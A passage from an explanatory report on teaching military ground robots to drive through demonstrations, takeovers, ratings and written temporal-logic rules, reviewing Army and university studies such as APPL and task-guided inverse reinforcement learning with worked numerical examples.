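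Keeping track of uncertainty does not solve this. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that most such methods assume that one of the robot's explanations for what the person did is right. It proposes that the robot measure how well its best explanation fits the person's actions, and learn less when the fit is poor. That would limit the damage from the soldier's correction, but someone would still have to add the missing feature.

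For covert movement, the missing feature is an observer's line of sight. Wigness told Brady in 2018 that areas "likely visible by adversaries" could be added later. Computing these areas is not especially hard. *Stratified Topological Autonomy for Long-Range Coordination (STALC)*, a 2025 paper on planning for teams of robots, uses maps of what one or two observers can see, and counts a vehicle as in cover when an observer at a given place cannot see it. Knowing where the observers are is harder, and is a job for intelligence staff rather than the person at the controls.

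### The road, the grass and the sniper

An extra feature can conflict with the old ones. In the sniper example, the robot had already learned to drive on roads and avoid grass. Marshall presumes that it would drive onto the grass to stay out of view, but the researchers' paper does not report a trial with a sniper. The closest equivalent in the paper is the danger zones.

If a robot picks the route with the lowest weighted sum, whether it stays hidden from a sniper depends on the weights and the distances. Suppose each metre of road adds one point, each metre of grass adds three, and each metre in the sniper's view adds another five. The direct route is 40 metres of road, 20 of them in view, and totals 140 points. A hidden route with 20 metres of road and 30 of grass totals 110, so the robot stays hidden. At the next village, the direct route is the same, but the hidden route has 60 metres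 of grass and totals 200, so the robot drives down the road in front of the sniper.

The calculation is correct. At five points per metre, being seen is bad, but a long enough detour is worse. A commander might accept that trade-off if the robot were carrying blood to a casualty, but not if its discovery would give away the platoon. If the commander meant that the robot must never be seen, no fixed weight can express that for every possible detour. The robot needs a rule, which a later Army project added to this same kind of learning.

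Marshall writes that humans assigned the weights, but in the paper the robot learns them from demonstrations. This difference also matters, because an officer could look at an assigned weight and object to it. A learned weight depends on how far the driver happened to swerve, and the driver may never have considered what else that swerve would imply.

### Newer work on off-road driving

Researchers still build on the village trials. *TravSUITE*, an October 2026 paper on inverse reinforcement learning and terrain, cites the 2018 version. Recent work has made progress in reducing the data a robot needs, improving its features and making it easier for a person to adjust afterwards.

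Nagariya, Filev and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Autonomy*, taught a simulated vehicle from about five minutes of driving. The driver preferred mud to rock and rock to water, and avoided impassable ground altogether. Training covered only choices between adjacent terrains in this order, such as mud or rock. The vehicle then made the choice the driver would have made in all seven test scenarios, including some it had never faced, such as mud against impassable ground. However, the simulator labelled the terrain for it using only four categories, so a shrine would have had to be labelled as one of them.

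Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025), in *CREStE*, replaced the hand-picked list with features from large vision models trained on internet images, which can distinguish many things that nobody has named in advance. They trained their robot on three hours of driving, mostly in parks, neighbourhoods and city centres, and had a person mark the bad routes among a set of alternatives. The work had some funding from the Army and DARPA. With the same features but without the marked routes, the robot needed human help more than three times as often. On a two-kilometre trail, the robot trained with the marked routes needed help once, while the best competing method needed it 48 times and did not finish.

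Marking bad routes directly resolves the ambiguity in the worked example. If the driver marks the open field as wrong, the road-avoiding explanation no longer fits. Marking would also let a legal adviser, who may not be skilled with a game controller, flag every route that passes too close to a mosque. The robot might then learn to recognise mosques, since its features may well distinguish them from houses. It still could not tell whether a distant observer can see it. It plans from a single moment's view and keeps no memory of what it saw earlier.

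Other researchers let people change a robot's preferences without driving. In *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning* (2025), a user picks pairs of terrain images and indicates how strongly they prefer one to the other, and the costmap changes without retraining. In *From Language Priors to Field Adaptation*, Schwaiger, Seyser and colleagues (2026) start with about 300 common-sense comparisons written by a language model and refine them with a small number of human judgements about which patch of ground is easier to cross. They tested this on recorded images, and they argue that no single label can be right for every task because how passable ground is depends on the terrain, the vehicle and the mission. A commander can read a list of stated preferences much more easily than a set of weights inferred from four drives.

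At the other extreme, *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) uses 1,130 kilometres of GPS tracks from public sources. In tests on a real vehicle, its routes were within 5.5 per cent of the length of a human's. This much data averages out any one driver's quirks, but the people who left the tracks were presumably not trying to avoid being seen, so a robot that drives like them will have learned what is normal on civilian trails.

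*PATH* (2026) recommends routes and speeds to people driving vehicles remotely. It learned from expert drivers, some of whom took more risk than others to save time, even in identical off-road conditions. The system keeps this range of driving styles instead of averaging them, and lets the operator choose from it. In a military version, a commander could set the acceptable risk before the robot left, so it would not depend on which soldier had taught the robot.

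## Teaching by takeover and rating: the Army and University of Texas experiments

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and the Army Research Laboratory developed Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning (APPL), a family of methods that lets teachers change less than the covert-driving trials did. The robot keeps the navigation software its engineers wrote, and the teacher alters only a few of the software's settings. The teacher can demonstrate a whole drive (APPLD), take over when the robot does badly (APPLI) or rate its driving (APPLE).

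### Eight settings

Most of the experiments used a Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot with a laser scanner and a top speed of two metres per second. One program plans the robot's route to the destination, and a second, the Dynamic Window Approach planner, chooses each movement along the way. The second program samples combinations of speed and turning rate, predicts where each would take the robot, rejects those that would hit something and picks the best of those left.

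Three settings determine what counts as best by weighting distance from obstacles, closeness to the planned route and progress towards the goal. Two more cap the robot's speed and turning rate, and two set how many speeds and turning rates the planner samples. The eighth sets the safety margin around obstacles.

Any single choice of settings is a compromise. A planner that samples few movements may miss the only one that fits through a narrow gap, while one that samples many needs more computing time, so the robot has to slow down.

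### One drive through a maze

In *APPLD* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2020), one of the researchers drove the Jackal once through a maze with a curving passage, an obstacle field, a narrow corridor and an open space. The driver had played video games but did not know how the planner worked. He or she tried to get through quickly and safely, and took 52 seconds.

Software first looked for moments when the laser readings and the driver's commands changed character. It found three, which split the drive into four stretches, or contexts, matching the four parts of the maze. For each context, it then replayed the recorded sensor data to the planner under many different settings and kept the ones that minimised

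sum of (driver's command − planner's command)²

over the whole stretch. This took about eight hours on a laptop. Finally, the researchers trained a small neural network to recognise which context a laser scan came from. As the robot drives, the network classifies each new scan, and the robot uses the settings for the context that won most of the recent votes, so one misread scan does not change how it drives.

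| Part of the maze | Learned speed limit (default 0.50 m/s) | Learned safety margin (default 0.30 m) | Teacher's time | Trained robot's mean time | Default robot's mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curve | 0.80 m/s | 0.19 m | 12.1 s | 9.4 s | 30.2 s |
| Obstacle field | 0.71 m/s | 0.39 m | 9.0 s | 7.7 s | 12.3 s |
| Narrow corridor | 0.25 m/s | 0.40 m | 24.1 s | 19.1 s | 49.5 s |
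| Open space | 1.59 m/s | 0.42 m | 7.3 s | 7.2 s | 15.1 s |

The trained robot completed all ten runs in every part of the maze. With the default settings, the robot failed eight of ten runs in the corridor, and each failure counted as 60 seconds. Splitting the drive was essential, because when the researchers fitted one group of settings to the whole drive, the robot failed at least nine of ten runs everywhere except the open space.

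The researchers repeated the exercise with a different robot and planner in a university hallway, where the driver wanted smooth, straight movement at a speed suited to an office. Settings learned from a 17-second drive matched the driver's commands more closely than settings that roboticists had spent several days tuning by hand.

### Four takeovers

In *APPLI*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2020) replaced the full demonstration, which includes places where the robot already drives well, with four short takeovers. One of the researchers followed the robot through an obstacle course. It got stuck twice, turning on the spot and backing up. It also drove poorly twice, first crawling across open ground and then entering a corridor jerkily. Each time, the researcher drove it back to where the trouble had started and showed it a better way through. Software fitted settings to each takeover as before.

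To determine when a lesson applies, the robot uses a network that matches the current scan to the most similar takeover and gives the match a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the score is 0.8 or higher, the robot uses the settings from that takeover. Otherwise, it returns to the defaults.

Over five runs, the robot averaged 134 seconds with the default settings, 78 with settings from a full demonstration and 71 with settings from the four takeovers. On a course it had not seen, the times were 109, 62 and 59 seconds. The researchers suggest that the full demonstration did worse than the takeovers because the teacher had driven slowly in places where the planner needed no help.

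They then ran seven versions of the system 12 times each on 300 simulated courses, from nearly open to densely cluttered, for a total of 25,200 runs. The robot taught by all four takeovers was significantly faster than the default robot on 44 per cent of the courses and significantly slower on 3 per cent, about what chance would produce. A robot taught only by the two takeovers for getting stuck gained very little, as it was faster on 6 per cent and slower on 4 per cent. The researchers included this version to imitate a distracted or inexperienced teacher, who would notice a stuck robot but not a slow one.

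Without the confidence check, the robot with two lessons was slower than the default on half the courses, because it used settings meant for tight spots throughout each course. With four lessons, removing the check made little difference. The check therefore matters most when a robot has had only one or two lessons, as may be the case in the field.

### Good job, bad job

Some people don't want to take control of a moving robot. In *APPLE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), the teacher rates the robot instead. The robot starts with several groups of settings, including some from earlier takeovers. It learns to predict the rating each group would earn in the current situation, then uses the group with the highest predicted rating.

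In the physical trial, one of the researchers followed the robot for about 30 minutes and pressed a button whenever it drove badly. The system recorded a rating twice a second and counted the absence of a press as approval. The robot trained on these ratings averaged 75 seconds on the training course, compared with 80 for one taught by takeover and 143 for one using the default settings. On a new course, the times were 84, 86 and 151 seconds. The difference between rating and takeover was not statistically significant, but the teacher achieved a similar result without steering.

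The simulated trials used 250 courses for training and 50 for testing. A formula stood in for the human and gave higher ratings the faster the robot moved along its route. It gave 2.5 million ratings, which would take a person rating once a second about a month without sleep. The researchers point out that the formula still rewarded speed as the robot approached a narrow exit, where a person would want it to slow down.

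Wang and colleagues acknowledge that counting silence as approval, though convenient, is not standard and can be undesirable. A soldier who looks away for a minute to answer the radio gives the robot 120 good ratings. Inattention does less harm with takeovers, because the robot keeps its existing settings.

### What the teacher cannot change

A teacher who drives recklessly can raise an APPL robot's speed limit or shrink its safety margin, but cannot teach the planner to accept a movement it predicts will end in a collision. A robot that copies its driver's actions directly lacks this protection unless engineers add it.

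The protection still depends on the settings. One of the four takeovers cut the safety margin from 30 centimetres to 2, presumably because the robot could not otherwise fit through a gap. The collision check still applied, but with almost no allowance for errors in the laser or the steering. Even before any teaching, the engineered software did not prevent all collisions. The default robot failed in the maze corridor because it hit things while trying to free itself after getting stuck. The planner also works from distances to the nearest obstacles, so it cannot tell a wall from a person.

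Engineers can also limit the range of each setting. In one version of APPLE, the robot could choose any speed limit from 0.2 to 2 metres per second and any safety margin from 10 to 60 centimetres. A commander who wanted vehicles to keep to walking pace near civilians could have engineers cap the speed at 1.4 metres per second, and no later teacher could override the cap. An officer with no training in robotics can check a limit like that, and could also question a margin that had fallen to 2 centimetres. But most orders don't correspond to any of the eight settings. The order to stay fifty metres from a mosque would need a change to the route planner or a separate rule.

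### Faster than the teacher

The trained robot finished the maze in 43 seconds, nine seconds faster than its teacher. More than half of that gain came in the narrow corridor, where the teacher had been slowest. Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement to smoother driving, since the teacher sometimes stopped and started or overshot a turn. That explanation is plausible. The robot did learn some caution in the corridor, where its speed limit was half the default, but it still got through faster than the teacher had.

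The researchers had good reason to welcome the extra speed in a maze, where the driver was trying to be quick. But a soldier might go slowly on purpose, stopping for ten seconds at every corner to listen. None of the eight settings makes a robot stop and listen, so the fitting process would have to either lower the speed limit, which would make the robot creep round the corner, or treat the pause as error, which would make it drive past without stopping.

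Soldiers may not know they are teaching. The Army Research Laboratory quotes the researcher Garrett Warnell saying that soldiers could improve autonomous systems "simply by operating their vehicles as normal". But a soldier driving as normal is following that day's orders, which may be to spare a damaged axle or wait for a slower vehicle. A recording of the driving would not include those orders.

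The later APPL papers treat a teacher's caution as a defect. In *APPLR*, Xu, Dhamankar and colleagues (2020) argue that learning from a demonstration limits a robot to its teacher's performance, which may not be very good. They instead trained a robot by trial and error in simulation, rewarding it for reaching the goal quickly and penalising it for coming too close to obstacles. It finished a real course in 34 seconds, compared with 43 for a robot taught by demonstration. The researchers attributed part of the difference to the teacher, who had been "relatively conservative in some places".

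In *APPL*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021) combined the four methods in a cycle. A robot trained in simulation went through four real environments in turn. It did well in the first, and people taught it by demonstration in the second, by takeover in the third and by rating in the fourth. Each kind of teaching made the robot faster in the environment where it was used, although the gain from takeovers was not statistically significant.

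The robot then returned to simulation and practised with what each person had taught it, but only on courses where the taught version outperformed the original. The researchers measured performance by travel time, so the robot would keep lessons that made it quicker and probably lose those that made it slower for a good reason. Whoever chooses the measure of success can therefore override every teacher. For a military robot, the measure should follow from the commander's intent, and travel time is the wrong one if the commander cares most about staying hidden.

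### Reading a takeover

A soldier who takes the controls from a robot in a lane could move the joystick in much the same way for any of four reasons. The soldier may want the robot to go somewhere else, or to go to the same place more quietly. There may be a wire across the lane that will be gone tomorrow, or the soldier may be tired of waiting.

The APPLI teacher labeled each takeover as a response to either failure or poor driving, but neither label covers a robot heading to the wrong destination. If the soldier took over to send it elsewhere, the software would still learn speed and clearance from the detour.

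Researchers working with robot arms met this problem earlier. Engineers had usually treated a push on a moving arm as a disturbance, so the arm yielded and then returned to its planned path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. As in the covert-driving trials, the robot shifts its weights towards the features of the human's path, so the correction also applies in other places. If someone pushes the arm closer to one table, it will also move closer to the next.

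A robot can learn too much from a correction. A person who pushes a robot's arm down towards a table may also tilt the cup it is holding, and the robot may learn that tilting is good. One remedy is to update only the feature that the person most likely meant to change. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018) reproduces the abstract of a study by Bajcsy, Dragan and two colleagues at Rice University, in which people taught the robot better when it learned one feature at a time.

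*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* describes another remedy, in which the robot learns less from corrections that its known features explain poorly. It estimates how well they explain a correction from the person's effort. If someone pushes mostly sideways and the arm moves a little closer to the table, they were probably not trying to change its distance from the table, because pushing down would have been easier. In a study with 12 people, a robot that made this check behaved more like they were trying to teach it to when it lacked the relevant feature, and did no worse when it had the feature.

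The same paper describes how such a check can fail. Twelve people guided the arm to keep a cup of coffee away from their own bodies. The robot had a feature for a laptop on the table but none for the person's body. From one starting position, its features could not account for the movements, and its confidence stayed low. From another, some of the paths also kept clear of the laptop, and from one such path the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Its confidence was much lower when it used all 12 demonstrations together, because other people had ignored the laptop.

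*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026), a Yale study separate from the APPL work, also looks at when people step in. It uses 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. It assumes that people prefer the corrected movement to what the robot was about to do, and that they judge the robot's behaviour to be getting steadily worse before they step in.

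The corrected movement was a better guide to what the person wanted the robot to achieve, while the period before the takeover was better for predicting when the person would step in. In one set of tests, a model trained on that period was off by 0.94 seconds on average, compared with 1.18 seconds for a model trained on the corrected movement. A combination of the two did well at both tasks, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

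Wang does not treat a correction as a demonstration of ideal behaviour, because it may be only an acceptable way out of a bad situation. People's decisions to step in do not always match whether the robot is failing. The study has not yet tested whether a robot that learns this way needs fewer corrections afterwards.

### A patrol on the track

Suppose a robot is carrying water along a forest track, and the soldier walking behind it sees an enemy patrol ahead. The soldier sensibly takes the controls, drives the robot through the scrub until the patrol has passed, and brings it back to the track.

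This robot learns a cost for each kind of ground and takes the route with the lowest total. It started with a cost of 1 for each metre of track and 2 for each metre of scrub. It had planned to drive 40 metres along the track, and the soldier replaced 30 of them with scrub. A common rule for learning from corrections changes each cost in proportion to the difference between the two routes:

new cost = old cost − 0.02 × (metres in the soldier's route − metres in the planned route)

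The 0.02 sets how fast the robot learns. The cost of track rises to 1 − 0.02 × (10 − 40) = 1.6, and the cost of scrub falls to 2 − 0.02 × (30 − 0) = 1.4. The next day, the robot can reach its destination by 100 metres of track or 100 metres of scrub. Before the takeover, the track would have cost 100 and the scrub 200. Now the track costs 160 and the scrub 140, so the robot drives into the scrub even though no patrol is in sight. If engineers have cleared mines from the track but not the scrub, the soldier's takeover has made the robot more likely to be blown up, even though it was a good decision at the time.

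The remedies from the robot-arm studies offer limited help here. The robot has no feature for patrols, but "avoid tracks" explains the soldier's steering very well, just as the laptop explained some of the movements with the coffee. If the robot is 90 per cent confident in that explanation and reduces its update to match, track costs 1.54 and scrub 1.46, so it still prefers scrub. If it updates only the cost of track, it stays on the track, because scrub still costs 2. But a second patrol would raise the cost of track to 2.2, and the robot would then prefer scrub.

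The error could be worse if the robot assumes its behaviour was deteriorating before the takeover, because it would then count the last few metres of good driving as further evidence against tracks.

An APPL robot would make a smaller mistake. It has no setting for tracks, so it could not learn to avoid them, but it might learn to stray further from its planned route wherever the laser scan resembled that stretch of forest. Without such a setting, no number of takeovers could teach it to leave a track when a patrol approaches.

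The soldier could prevent the false lesson by telling the robot not to learn from the detour. The game controller in the Army and Carnegie Mellon trial had a separate trigger for recording lessons, but a soldier with a patrol approaching may squeeze both triggers. It would be safer to store every takeover and let the robot learn from it only after someone confirms the reason, although the robot would keep making its real mistakes until someone had time to review the takeovers.

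## Adding written rules to demonstrations: the Army's river-crossing project

A soldier who steers a robot off a track and into the scrub to avoid a patrol may teach it to avoid tracks in general. Written rules can limit such false lessons by specifying what the robot must always do, leaving it to learn the rest from demonstrations. In July 2020, the Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Austin started a three-year project that came to rely on this combination.

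The project's announcement includes Craig Lennon's example of a river crossing. The robot already has a procedure for danger areas that someone wrote for the unit. During a rehearsal at a river in a friendly area, a soldier teaches the robot how to cross, continuing until it can give assurance that it will cross safely and still follow the procedure. On the mission, the robot crosses by itself.

### What the project promised and what it delivered

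The Army Research Laboratory planned to test the software on simulated robots in the first year and on a Clearpath Warthog by mid-2022. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Army gives ground robots driver education for difficult tasks* (2020) describes the Warthog as an amphibious all-terrain vehicle, so it could plausibly cross a river. By 2023, the system was supposed to learn from demonstrations while continually updating a numerical estimate of how well it could perform each new behaviour. Soldiers would use this estimate to decide when to rely on the robot. The announcement acknowledged that this would be difficult and quoted the Defense Innovation Board's warning about certifying systems that keep learning.

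The published results cover parts of the plan. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) sets out a way to combine demonstrations with written rules. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) extends the work and reports a trial on a simulated Warthog. Lennon and Ufuk Topcu, who led the university's side of the project, co-wrote both papers.

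*A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) reports that a real Warthog drove itself around a building at a test site. But the vehicle had learned by trial and error in a simulator, from rewards that engineers wrote, and the researchers left tasks written in temporal logic to future work. No published trial appears to show a real vehicle that learned from a soldier's demonstrations under a written rule, for river crossing or any other task.

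### Reading a rule aloud

In the simulated Warthog trial, the rule was:

Pr(¬gravel U goal) ≥ 0.9

This means "the probability that the robot stays off gravel until it reaches the goal is at least 0.9". Pr stands for probability, ¬ for "not" and U for "until". "Gravel" and "goal" are labels that are either true or false of each place on the robot's map. Two more symbols, G for "always" and F for "eventually", cover many simple orders.

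The order to stay fifty metres from the village mosque is easy to write this way. Someone labels every square within fifty metres of the building "near_mosque", and the rule is:

Pr(G ¬near_mosque) ≥ 0.99

In words, the probability that the robot always stays out of those squares is at least 0.99. An officer can draw the circle on a map, so the robot does not need to recognise a mosque through its camera. The rule also works if the teacher never heard the order. The robot must know its own position, though, so the officer should draw the circle a little wider to allow for GPS errors.

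### Learning under a rule

As in the covert-driving trials, the software searches for a reward function that explains the demonstrations. But it no longer assumes that the robot can see everything the teacher could, such as what is around a corner, and it allows for the robot acting on a partial and sometimes mistaken view. Djeumou and colleagues call this difference "information asymmetry".

The project describes the robot's circumstances with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model that lists the possible situations and the robot's possible actions. The model also gives the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the probability of each sensor reading in each situation.

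The software starts with arbitrary reward weights and searches for a policy that scores well under them and obeys the rule with the required probability. It then adjusts the weights so that the policy matches the teacher more closely, as in the earlier trials, and repeats both steps. Where several policies fit, it applies a version of the maximum-entropy principle called "causal entropy", in which each choice may depend on what has already happened but not on what comes later.

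To calculate how likely a policy is to follow the rule, the software tracks both the robot's position and where it stands under the rule. Under the gravel rule, the robot is either still on its way, at the goal without having touched gravel, or in violation. The probability of following the rule is the probability of reaching the goal without touching gravel.

The rule shapes the policy before the robot sets off, but nothing in the method would stop a robot that headed for gravel during a mission. By contrast, the Naval Postgraduate School's Ethical Control is a scheme for checking rules while a mission is under way.

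### From a maze to a village

The smallest test was a maze of 14 cells, including some traps. The robot sensed only the walls next to it, so six of the cells looked identical. A teacher program supplied ten demonstrations. When the teacher could see the whole maze, a robot without a rule or a memory scored 57 per cent lower than when the teacher's view was also limited. A memory of earlier observations cut the loss to 18 per cent. The rule "never enter a trap", at a threshold of 0.9, almost eliminated it.

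The researchers also tried the maze rule without any demonstrations, and the robot mostly stayed where it was, which kept it out of traps. When they added a penalty for taking time, it achieved the best score possible with its limited view. The rule and the time penalty were therefore enough in the maze without demonstrations. Demonstrations should be more useful where the teacher has preferences that nobody has written down, such as how much grass the robot may cross to save a minute.

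In a harder game, the robot had to reach an exit without being detected by two players who moved along fixed routes. The routes were unknown to the robot, the players' speed was uncertain, and the robot could spot them only when they were nearby and it was scanning. Without a rule, the robot failed to learn the task, and its behavior seemed aimed only at avoiding the players. With the rule "avoid detection until you reach the exit", at a threshold of 0.98, it learned an optimal policy.

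Rules did not always help. In a game where the robot had to intercept another player, adding a rule made no difference because the reward features could already express the rule.

A person drove a simulated Warthog through a village ten times, preferring road to grass and grass to gravel but often crossing gravel anyway. The robot could see only four map squares in any direction and identified terrain correctly 90 per cent of the time. It drove on gravel when trained on the drives alone, but reached a goal without doing so when the rule was added to the same drives.

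The covert-driving trials treated whatever the driver did as correct. Here the researchers set the "true" reward in advance, with a penalty of 30 for gravel and 2 for grass, and by that standard their driver was careless. By adding a rule, they could overrule the driver about gravel and still use the driver's example for the rest of the route. A commander could do the same. However, the better score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose both the rule and the reward used for scoring, and both disfavoured gravel.

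### Breaking the rule one time in ten

A threshold of 0.9 lets the robot break the rule on one run in ten. If runs are independent, a robot that only just meets the threshold has a 35 per cent chance of completing ten runs without a violation. If forty such robots each made one run, there would be four violations on average. The formula also treats clipping the edge of the gravel and driving across all of it as the same failure.

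Some of these violations may not be accidents. If a shortcut over gravel saves time, the policy with the highest score may take it on one run in ten and avoid gravel on the other nine, which in a soldier would be deliberate disobedience.

The threshold cannot always be raised to 1, because a robot that sometimes skids or misreads the ground may have no policy that is certain to keep the rule. The highest threshold in the paper is 0.995. Orders do not include a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold. An engineer could choose it for a rule about gravel, but for a rule about a mosque, the choice should belong to someone with the authority to accept the risk of a violation.

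Djeumou and colleagues also let a policy fall short of the threshold, so that the software always finds an answer, but they subtract a penalty proportional to the shortfall from the policy's score. If the penalty is 100 times the shortfall, a policy that keeps the rule with probability 0.85 instead of 0.9 loses 5 points, and the software still chooses it if its route scores 6 points more. The same trade arose in the sniper example, where a long enough detour made it worthwhile to be seen. A very large penalty makes such trades unlikely. The software also calculates the probability that a policy keeps the rule, so an engineer could reject any policy that falls short.

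### A probability that depends on a model

The accuracy of the calculated probability depends on the model used to calculate it. The paper lists as a limitation that the software needs an existing model of how the robot moves and how reliable its sensors are. In the Warthog trial, the researchers built the model from the simulator's map and set the reliability of the terrain recognition themselves.

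A small drop in sensor accuracy can greatly reduce a robot's chance of avoiding the terrain it should. Suppose a route passes three patches of gravel, and the robot keeps off each one it recognises. If it recognises each patch with probability 0.97, it avoids all three with probability 0.97³, or about 0.91, which meets a threshold of 0.9. If rain cuts recognition to 0.9, the probability of avoiding all three falls to 0.73, but the figure in the robot's paperwork would still be 0.91.

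Neary and colleagues found an error of this kind on their real Warthog. They wanted it to reach its destination with a probability of at least 0.95. They split the route into six short legs, trained a separate policy for each, and tested each policy 100 times in a simple simulator. One policy succeeded only 90 per cent of the time, so they trained it further until it stopped failing. Multiplying the success rates for the six legs gives 0.951, just above the target. But even 100 successes in 100 tests are compatible with a true success rate of 97 per cent, so the true probability of reaching the destination could have been below the target.

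The vehicle completed this route. The researchers then blocked it with a barricade, and the software planned a route around the other side of the building. The new route worked in all five runs in a more detailed simulator that ran the robot's full software, but it failed on the real vehicle. On one leg, the Warthog could not turn to the heading it needed, probably because the simulator misrepresented turning on loose gravel. The researchers made the turns gentler and retrained three legs, after which the vehicle completed the route consistently. Training the legs separately made the fault easy to isolate, but the researchers found it only by driving the vehicle on the gravel.

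Lennon's soldier could test the robot at the rehearsal river, but showing that it is reliable through trials alone would take many crossings. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the robot succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time, the soldier would have to watch 29 crossings in a row without a failure. Showing a 99 per cent success rate would take 299. The researchers wanted a good model because it reduces the number of trials needed, but someone has to build it for that robot, load and river. The river on the mission may also have a faster current or a softer bed than the rehearsal river.

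### What "until" requires

A rule can also fail because its formula does not mean what its author thinks. Djeumou and colleagues write that their gravel rule "does not necessarily enforce" reaching the goal. They explain that the rule means the robot should not drive on gravel if it reaches the goal.

The usual definition of "until" is stricter. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) defines "A until B" as true if B happens now or later and A is true at every step before that. A run in which the robot never reaches the goal therefore breaks the gravel rule. The threshold of 0.9 allows some such runs, but a robot that never reaches the goal on any run cannot meet it.

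The paper's own notation fits the strict definition, in which "until" requires the goal to happen. It defines "eventually goal" as "true until goal". Since "true" always holds, without that requirement even a robot that stayed parked forever would count as eventually arriving.

There is also a weaker operator, usually called "weak until", that forbids gravel before the goal without requiring the robot to get there. The three readings give different verdicts on the same drives:

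| What the robot does | Standard "until" | The paper's explanation | "Weak until" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the goal without touching gravel | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Crosses gravel and reaches the goal | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Stays parked on the grass | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Gets stuck on gravel and never arrives | Broken | Kept | Broken |

The mistake is probably in the explanation, not the software, which calculates the probability of reaching states that satisfy the rule. The mistake did no visible harm, since the simulated robot still reached a goal. In the detection game, the rule was probably useful because of its strict meaning. A rule against being seen would add little for a robot that already prioritized only hiding, but a rule that also required it to reach the exit gave it an incentive to move.

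An officer who wants the robot to stay out of the river until the far bank is clear might write "¬crossing U clear". But this formula also requires the bank to become clear eventually. If the enemy holds the bank all night and the robot waits, it has obeyed the officer but broken the formula. If the bank is clear on only 80 per cent of nights, no policy can satisfy the formula with a probability of at least 0.9. "Weak until" solves this problem by letting the robot wait indefinitely.

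Under both versions, once the bank has been clear for a moment, the robot may enter the water even if a patrol has since arrived, because the condition has already been met. To require a clear bank throughout the crossing, the officer needs a different rule, "G(crossing → clear)", where the arrow means "only if". But if a patrol appears while the robot is in midstream, the robot breaks this rule whatever it does next.

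These errors are common even among people with relevant training. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studies misconceptions about linear temporal logic, the kind used here, and warns that software will apply a rule even if the person who wrote it misunderstands it. In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann gave 62 people rules in a related logic for a simulated game of capture the flag, and asked whether the rules would keep a player safe and let it complete its task. The participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average, and the researchers concluded that their data did not support the common belief that such rules are easy for people to check.

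An officer should therefore not have to approve a formula by reading it. Software could show the officer a few drives like those in the table, and the officer could mark which ones obey the order. If the officer accepts the drive in which the robot waits all night but that drive violates the formula, someone has to rewrite the formula.

### Ground that nobody demonstrated

A rule covers only the hazards that someone thought to name. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) addresses terrain that appears in neither the rules nor the demonstrations. A person drove a simulated Warthog almost entirely on asphalt, in a part of a village without mud, and the researchers then tested the robot where there was mud.

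The robot had never encountered mud, so the maximum-entropy method from the covert drives left the weight for mud at its starting value of zero, just as the live-teaching robot had no learned weight for danger zones. Because the driver had avoided grass, the weight for grass became negative, and the robot preferred mud to grass.

The risk-averse method considers many possible reward functions. Each of the three terrains could have a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 64 combinations, and the software calculates how well each explains the drives. If the drives leave a terrain's weight almost completely uncertain, the robot uses the lowest value, −2. Otherwise, it uses the average of the four values, weighted by their probability. In one version, the researchers also gave the software a preference among terrains in advance.

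| Method | Asphalt weight | Grass weight | Mud weight | Share of drive in mud, three tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum entropy | 0.57 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 31%, 17%, 90% |
| Risk-averse, no preference given | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.69 | 21%, 0%, 0% |
| Risk-averse, preference given | 1.00 | −0.69 | −1.25 | 6%, 0%, 0% |

The extra caution made the route in the second test more than 60 per cent longer. In the third test, the risk-averse robot that was given no preference took a slightly shorter route than the maximum-entropy robot and still avoided the mud.

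Engineers' choices accounted for some of this caution. Mud fell just short of the cut-off for using the lowest weight, so the robot used the average of −2, −1, 0 and 1, which is −0.5. A terrain the robot knows nothing about therefore starts out rated as bad, which would not happen if the range were centred on zero. If the cut-off had been slightly lower and no preference had been given, mud and grass would both have received −2, and the robot would have had no reason to prefer grass.

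In the paper's opening illustration, the unfamiliar terrain is water. A robot with this kind of caution would avoid a river until someone showed it how to cross, as Lennon's soldier does. But the robot would have to recognize the water. The simulator gave the Warthog perfect terrain labels, and the method needs a feature for the unfamiliar terrain even though the robot has no experience of it.

Ellis has since worked on finding such features automatically, and by 2025 had a joint post at the Army laboratory and the university, according to the UT Center for Autonomy's *Christian C. Ellis*. *Temporally Consistent Unsupervised Segmentation for Mobile Robot Perception* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that groups similar-looking patches of ground in video from a moving robot without anyone naming them first. The groups have to stay consistent from frame to frame so that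 the robot doesn't treat the same terrain as new. On one set of off-road videos, the method matched human labels for 82 per cent of pixels across whole sequences, compared with 64 per cent for an earlier method adapted to video.

The software has to process the whole video before it assigns the final groups, and the researchers had not yet put it on a robot. A group without a name could still be useful for risk-averse learning, since the robot could use it to detect ground it had never driven on. But a person has to look at a group and label it "mud" before anyone can write a rule about mud.

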